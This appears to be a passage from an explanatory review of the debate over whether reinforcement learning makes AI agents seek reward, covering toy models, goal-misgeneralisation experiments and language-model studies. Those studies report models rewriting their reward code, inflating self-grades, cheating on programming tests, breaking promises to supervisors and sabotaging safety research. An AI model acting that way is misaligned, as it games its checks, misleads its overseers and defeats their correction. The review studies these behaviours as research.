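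The first reason is a strong objection to proofs of global optimality that assume such exploration, like the one by Huang and colleagues. It is a weaker objection to the results about stationary points by Jin and colleagues and by Döring and colleagues, because those results don't need such exploration. The second reason applies only if the agent can alter its own training program, which ordinary training is not meant to allow.

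Even a proof that training always reaches an optimal policy would not show what that policy aims for, because both robots are optimal if tidying cans and pressing the button always coincide in training. But where pressing the button earns more reward than tidying, guaranteed convergence would produce a policy that presses the button instead of tidying, at least in the situations it trained on. Turner's argument therefore requires that training either exclude such opportunities or stop short of the optimum.

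### Evolution and selection for reward

Another objection is that training selects for reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict what humans seek. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives, but few people make that their aim. They care about things such as food, friends and children, which tended to go along with fitness in the past.

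Training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that humans are good evidence here. He argued that much more goes on in human brains than a search for high reward, and that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which further selection would probably strengthen. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that language models learn from human text at the start of their development, so they understand concepts such as honesty very early, whereas humans evolved for a long time before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness.

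The analogy succeeds against the claim that selection for reward *must* produce reward-seekers. It gives little idea of how often it does.

### When reward and the task differ slightly

Christiano's main objection is that reward and task completion almost never coincide perfectly. A person rating answers may slightly prefer a confident answer to a correct one. A model that understands this can usually earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will reward than by doing the task. Gradient descent should then favour working out what the rater will reward, even if the model never discovers a hidden reward button. Christiano expects training to fall short of the optimal policy, but he regards higher reward as a strong reason to expect one policy over another.

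The size of this effect depends heavily on where training starts. Suppose a model begins each response either by working on the task or by working out what the grader wants, and that these approaches average scores of 0.95 and 0.97. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and a single parameter for the choice, the second approach takes this long to reach half of all responses:

| Starting share of grader-focused responses | Updates needed |
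|---|---|
| 10% | about 660 |
| 0.1% | about 51,000 |
| One in a million | about 50 million |

As Christiano argues, the reward difference sets the direction of change in every row. But if the approach is rare enough at the start, training ends before it matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, where the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first.

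Christiano also asked why Turner was not surprised that GPT-3 learned to use the meanings of words, since it began with no such ability for training to reinforce. Turner replied that supervised learning supplies an exact gradient towards the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning can only adjust what the agent actually does. That difference doesn't prevent reinforcement learning from creating new computations. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022.

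*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) tries to combine the two views. It identifies three kinds of policy that can all earn the highest reward. One seeks reward, or something close to it. Another has a long-term goal and earns reward so that developers will keep and deploy it. The third has a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing the tests in coding tasks and scoring well with the reward model in other tasks. Since all three can do equally well in training, which one training produces depends on other things, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning and which motives are simplest for the network to represent.

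Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to make a patchwork of motives less likely, because a patchwork has no suitable motive for a new kind of task. But they think training may not be varied enough for this to matter. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each would be enough.

### Selection by researchers

A different objection, from 2023, is that the researchers who design the algorithms aim for high reward even if the policies don't. They keep changing their methods until the return goes up, and they drop the methods that score badly. Algorithms may therefore get better at producing reward maximisers, whether or not PPO produces them today. Turner agreed that this pressure exists but thought it probably too weak to produce policies that aim for reward.

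Developers also select against visible reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris describe tests that offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that cares about its future influence declines, but one that cares only about immediate reward accepts, and its developers then try to remove the tendency before release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) therefore warns that looking only for models that care about reward would miss similar motives that are at least as plausible.

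### An inner algorithm that pursues reward

After Turner limited the essay's claim to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, Gwern argued that the claim is wrong even for them. These methods don't plan or model the world, but a network trained with them can learn an algorithm that does, a process called *meta-learning*.

In Gwern's example, there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs until it always pulls the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one and gets no reward. It has learned an action that used to be rewarded, as Turner's account predicts.

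Now suppose that REINFORCE trains a network over many such swaps, and that the network has memory and receives its past rewards as input. After training ends and the weights are fixed, the levers swap again. The network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other one.

Switching levers after five unrewarded pulls in a row can be the right choice. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one 20%, and they swap once in a thousand pulls on average. After a long run of rewards, the odds that a swap has just happened are about 1 to 750. Each unrewarded pull multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so four raise them to about 1 to 3, and a fifth makes a swap more likely than not. Simple reinforcement can therefore train a policy to act as if it were weighing evidence about where the reward is.

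This example refutes the inference that a simple update rule can only produce habits. It doesn't show how common such policies are, because two of its conditions favour them: the network receives its rewards as input, and the location of the reward keeps changing. A coding agent that reads test results and tries again works under somewhat similar conditions.

The example also does not clearly produce a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the task and the reward never conflict. Gwern notes that a short program that switches levers after enough misses could replace the trained network. The same behaviour can therefore come from a model of the world or from a fixed rule.

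Turner and Gwern had a similar disagreement about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through future moves and uses a network to evaluate positions. Turner argued that search guided by learned evaluations need not pursue reward, and might instead pursue something correlated with it, such as winning or capturing pieces. Gwern replied that enough search corrects the network's errors, so the program will sacrifice pieces to secure a win. Such sacrifices are good evidence that the program doesn't simply value pieces. They don't show whether it aims to win or to get the reward for winning, because the two coincide in every game.

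### What Turner revised

In December 2025, Turner gave up one part of the argument. Turner had reasoned in 2022 that an agent learns to tidy long before it knows anything about reward, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. Turner saw no more reason to expect early thoughts about reward than thoughts about the colour of the walls. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce thoughts about reward from the first update, and the updates can strengthen them.

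This is one of three reasons why Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. Another is that models might imitate the common story that clever AI systems always want reward. The third is that language models are easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who tried could probably make one prioritise reward.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser by itself. To count as a counterexample, a model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been trained or told to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by changing stored scores or deceiving the process that assigns them. This condition makes the prediction easier to satisfy than one would expect from the 2022 definition, because a model that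 reliably chose reward over the task but never tried to influence the signal would not count as a counterexample.

The sequel also argues that many people misread the evidence from language models because they use "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. One is specification gaming, in which a model earns reward by a route its designers did not intend, such as hardcoding test answers. The other is reward tampering, a form of reward optimisation, such as rewriting the scoring program to get a higher number. Because both have the same name, frequent cheating on tests looked like a refutation of Turner's essay. Gwern, for example, attributes reward hacking by Anthropic's Claude models to their optimising reward.

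The boundary between reward tampering and specification gaming is not always clear. One commenter described a model that was told to make a program run faster and changed the timer to report zero seconds. This is tampering if the timer counts as part of the reward mechanism. Another commenter regarded the timer as an input to that mechanism, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming.

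*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes two things the term can mean. One is training that reinforces bad behaviour because the reward function is flawed, and the other is cheating on a task that the prompt specifies. The two often occur together, but either can happen without the other.

### Testing the argument against the update equation

Some of Turner's claims follow directly from the mathematics. If every binned can brings a press throughout training, a reward for cans and a reward for presses give the same number at every step, so they produce identical updates and policies. When a can is binned without a press, or a press comes without a can, the policy's behaviour depends on the network, its starting weights and the situations it trained on, not on the name of the reward function.

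It also follows directly from the equation that if a policy sometimes gets more reward by skipping the task, exact updates make skipping it more likely in those situations.

Whether the update strengthens only the computation that produced the action is easy to check in a small example. Suppose the robot's log-odds of tidying are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where x₁ is 1 when a can is in view and x₂ is 1 when the network predicts a press. At first w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the prediction has no influence on what the robot does. The gradient of log p with respect to each weight is (1 − p)xᵢ. With both inputs at 1, an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the weights become 1.27 and 0.27. The prediction of a press now influences the robot, although it played no part in the action that earned the reward.

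The same would happen to an input for blue walls if every room were blue, but variety in training separates the two. Suppose the network trains on ten tasks, each with its own input, while an input for predicted reward is active in all ten. If training on each task adds 1 to the weight of every active input, each task's own input ends with a weight of 1 and the input for predicted reward ends with a weight of 10. On an eleventh task, predicted reward would have by far the most influence. But an input for "do what the instructions ask" could also be active in all ten tasks, and its weight would grow just as much wherever following instructions earned the reward.

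*Physics of RL* (2026) develops this idea in a larger toy model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and the policy can improve at both approaches. Reasoning about reward can win on a single task if it works better from the start or if the policy improves at it faster. When it works better from the start and carries over to other tasks at least as well as direct skill does, a greater variety of tasks makes it more likely to win, and enough variety can make up for its being very rare at first. The update equation implies none of these conditions. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help when the policy reasons about reward, an assumption its author considers probably unrealistic.

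When a language model reasons in writing, its thoughts about reward are sampled actions. If a correct answer begins with a sentence about what the grader will check, GRPO gives every token in that sentence the same positive advantage as the rest of the answer. Turner's 2022 account, in which thoughts about reward never occur and so are never reinforced, does not describe such a model. Still, training raises the sentence's probability relative to other openings only if responses that contain it score better on average.

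### Where the sides disagree

Both sides accept the equation and agree that PPO is meant to raise the return. They differ somewhat on whether training reaches the highest return, though Christiano and Turner both expect it to fall short. Part of the remaining dispute is over what "optimising reward" means. Gwern says that a program optimises reward when its behaviour adapts to get more of it, while Turner reserves the term for agents that would give up the task for reward.

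The substantive disagreement is about whether the trained policy acts for the sake of reward. The answer depends on how often a model already reasons about reward when training starts, how much more reward that reasoning earns, and how far it spreads to new tasks. Researchers can't infer these from the algorithm, but they can measure them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as reinforcement learning went on, an OpenAI model with no safety training increasingly did what it believed the grader rewarded.

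## Experiments on what trained policies pursue

If a coin brings reward in every training episode, a high score doesn't show whether the policy aims for the reward, the coin or the coin's location. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by moving the coin after training. They can also let the policy see its own reward or give it a way to change it.

### A coin at the end of every level

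In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so memorising a few routes would not have been enough.

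The researchers then put the coin in random places within the character's reach. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. Over so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level, the agent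 kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents collected the coin somewhat more often than that, so it may have influenced them slightly.

### Why the training reward could not separate the two goals

In every training level, heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward, so the reward could not determine which one PPO learned. More levels of the same kind would not change this. Which policy emerges depends on the network and the training algorithm, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn.

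When the coin was placed at random in 2% of the training levels, PPO learned to go for it much more often, and more randomisation increased this further. This happened even though little reward was at stake. If a policy that always goes right gets the coin in 59% of the random levels, it misses 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward.

Training will not always respond to such a small difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can come close to the highest training return while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the maximum. If training only gets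 within 0.01 of the maximum, it can therefore end at such a policy whenever α is 0.01 or less. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the policy against an adversary that searches for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in that level. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary keeps moving the coin away from the wall. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

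In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on random levels, but still sometimes failed. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in the conflicting levels and a simulator that can produce them.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. When training instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

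In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't find it by learning a location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to it. It had apparently learned to look for yellow things.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue rings, then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier study's result. In both studies the reward was compatible with either feature, so the preference must have come from something other than the reward, such as how the network processes particular images.

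These agents also chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the held-out pairs. An agent can therefore act as if it has stable preferences between objects that it never had to choose between in training.

Some agents were trained to reach one object and then another. They kept some preference for features of the first object, even though reaching it no longer earned any reward. In the simplest version, the first object never appeared in the second stage of training, so the old preference did not reduce the agent's reward and no update acted directly against it.

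A policy can also learn to pursue a means to reward. In another task from Langosco and colleagues, keys open chests, and only opening a chest gives a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

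### When the policy can see its reward

The CoinRun agents received no reward information as input, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents that receive it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could observe its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with positive rewards for correct visits and negative rewards for wrong ones. During training, a bot that knew the order went first, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

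At test time, the researchers replaced the bot with one that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated negative rewards, though it would have earned more by standing still.

In Gwern's lever example, a network with the same kind of input learned to switch levers when the rewards stopped. It probably learned this because the levers kept swapping during training, so it had to use its rewards to do well, whereas the sphere agent could follow a reliable guide. Receiving reward as an input makes it possible for a policy to pursue reward, but training must also favour using that input.

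PPO's critic learns to predict future reward, so its estimates can also be compared with the policy's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. PPO uses the critic only to compute updates during training, so the policy need not seek the states that the critic rates highest.

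### When the policy can set its reward

In a November 2026 experiment, Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three internal "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. It earned reward for reaching the goal and whenever these needs fell. One of its seven actions set all three needs to zero, so the agent could reset part of its own reward signal.

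The needs started at 0.5 each, and the reward for a step was the fall in the sum of their squares:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

These rewards cancel over an episode like those in potential-based shaping. An agent could therefore get at most the starting value, 0.75, from satisfying its needs, however often it pressed the reset. In the sampled mazes Metoyer checked, it could get at least 1.46 in total by pressing the reset once or twice and reaching the goal.

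The agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the reset earned a total of about 0.7, so they did not maximise reward either. Most of their policies were close to random. When the needs grew back slowly, these agents used the reset on 6–10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing actions at random. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

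Part of the reason may be that resetting the needs removes the extra reward for picking up the key and opening the door. This can't be the whole explanation, because under the same settings 11 of 20 runs learned the task without those rewards, while only 1 of 20 learned it with the reset. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs.

Language models can learn to control their reward more directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models answer a question and then grade their own answer, with the grade as the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE, not PPO. When Llama summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

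As a control, another version of the model also graded itself, but its reward depended only on the outside score. Its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. So ordinary overconfidence could account for more than half of the 0.92 gap, and using the grades as the reward probably caused the rest.

The update equation predicts this result. The reward depended only on the grade, so training reinforced high grades whether or not the summaries improved. A simple habit of writing a high number would produce the same behaviour, so the result does not show that the model wanted reward. One test would be to tell the trained model that its grade no longer counts and see whether it still inflates the grade.

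An older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), tested whether a model would alter its reward without being trained to do so. Carson Denison and others at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could agree with a user's political views in an early task, and mark unfinished work as complete on a checklist in a later one. The training used PPO and expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best-scoring responses. The last task, which the researchers used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

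The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts. Turner cites a lower count of 8, and treats the result as evidence that such models aren't inclined to tamper. The result does show that this model rarely tampered despite its history of gaming tasks. But a behaviour that occurs once in about 730 attempts is frequent enough for further training to reinforce it if it earns more reward.

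### The same reward with a different prompt

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Passing the tests earned reward even when the program didn't solve the problem. The models also began to behave badly in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, they still learned to cheat, but mostly without the other bad behaviour.

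*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results by training Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its prompt hinted at these tricks. By the end of training, it cheated almost every time.

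Jose and Stastny then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the rules. Learning to cheat clearly raised the average rate of such misbehaviour. When the training prompt said that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case", the rate was about the same as in models that had never learned to cheat.

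The two versions had the same reward function and both learned to cheat, so the reward alone can't explain why they behaved differently elsewhere. One explanation is that cheating with permission strengthens the habit of following instructions, while cheating without it strengthens a disregard for what people want. This fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the model was doing when it earned it. The misbehaviour also doesn't look like an attempt to get reward, because training had never rewarded the model for falsely accusing a colleague.

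The benefit of the prompt may depend on the model. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no benefit. They also tried to give the model the same permission by training it beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

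A model rewarded for cheating on some programming tasks can also cheat on new ones. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in programming environments where cheating earned reward. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could not both pass the tests and do as asked. Its cheating rate on these problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a set of principles, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat on such problems.

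This is close to a choice between reward and the task. But a model would cheat here whether it pursued passing tests or reward, and a learned habit could produce the same behaviour.

### Why written reasoning does not settle motive

Reasoning models often write about grading before they act. Turner points out that a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" is ambiguous evidence of what a model wants. The model may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

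The absence of such sentences is also weak evidence. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned about the grader in only 30–32%.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to serve the user because it expected graders to reward that. A researcher who looked only at its action would have counted the model as loyal to the user.

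### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues instead define reward-seeking by cause and effect. If a model does what it thinks the grader rewards, changing its belief about the grader should change its behaviour. They changed these beliefs by training models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader rewards but did not show AI systems acting on that information.

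Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough. A model that hears that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. The documents therefore gave the two opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants a feature f and users don't, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

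where p₁ is how often the first copy uses the feature and p₂ is how often the second does. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Across 14 programming tests, this measure rose between early and late versions of o3 whenever the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. It changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other three. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

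In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one side wanting honesty and the other a finished task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
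|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. It seems to have already acted as though finishing the task was what mattered, and to have changed its behaviour when told that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, had similar results.

Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. In a test of programming style, the effect of reversing the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the model had learned something broader than that trick. The increase was much smaller in a second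 model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. But the evidence that this sensitivity rises during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method can't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else.

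### How the results compare with Turner's criteria

None of these experiments clearly meets all of Turner's conditions for a counterexample, which include choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time:

| Experiment | Main result | Where it falls short of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | 2 of 80 runs learned the task with a reset action | The policies were nearly random and did not reliably choose the reset |
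| Africa and Ting | Reward near 0.95, accuracy near 0.05 on summaries | Few tasks, and no test of whether the model would give up a completed task for reward |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Changed its reward in 0.14% of attempts | Far below 70% |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Cheated on 38% of contradictory problems | Below 70%, and cheating did not change how the reward was computed |
| Højmark and colleagues | Broke a promise in 87% of cases | Breaking the promise completed the task |

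The 87% result passes Turner's threshold only if honesty is part of the task. The model gave up honesty for a finished program that it believed the grader would reward, so the dishonest choice served both reward and task completion. In the tests of programming style, the model could finish the program whichever style it chose.

A direct test would have a trained model choose between completing a task for no reward and raising the recorded reward without completing the task. The test would need to cover many kinds of work, and the model would need to believe that the reward was real.
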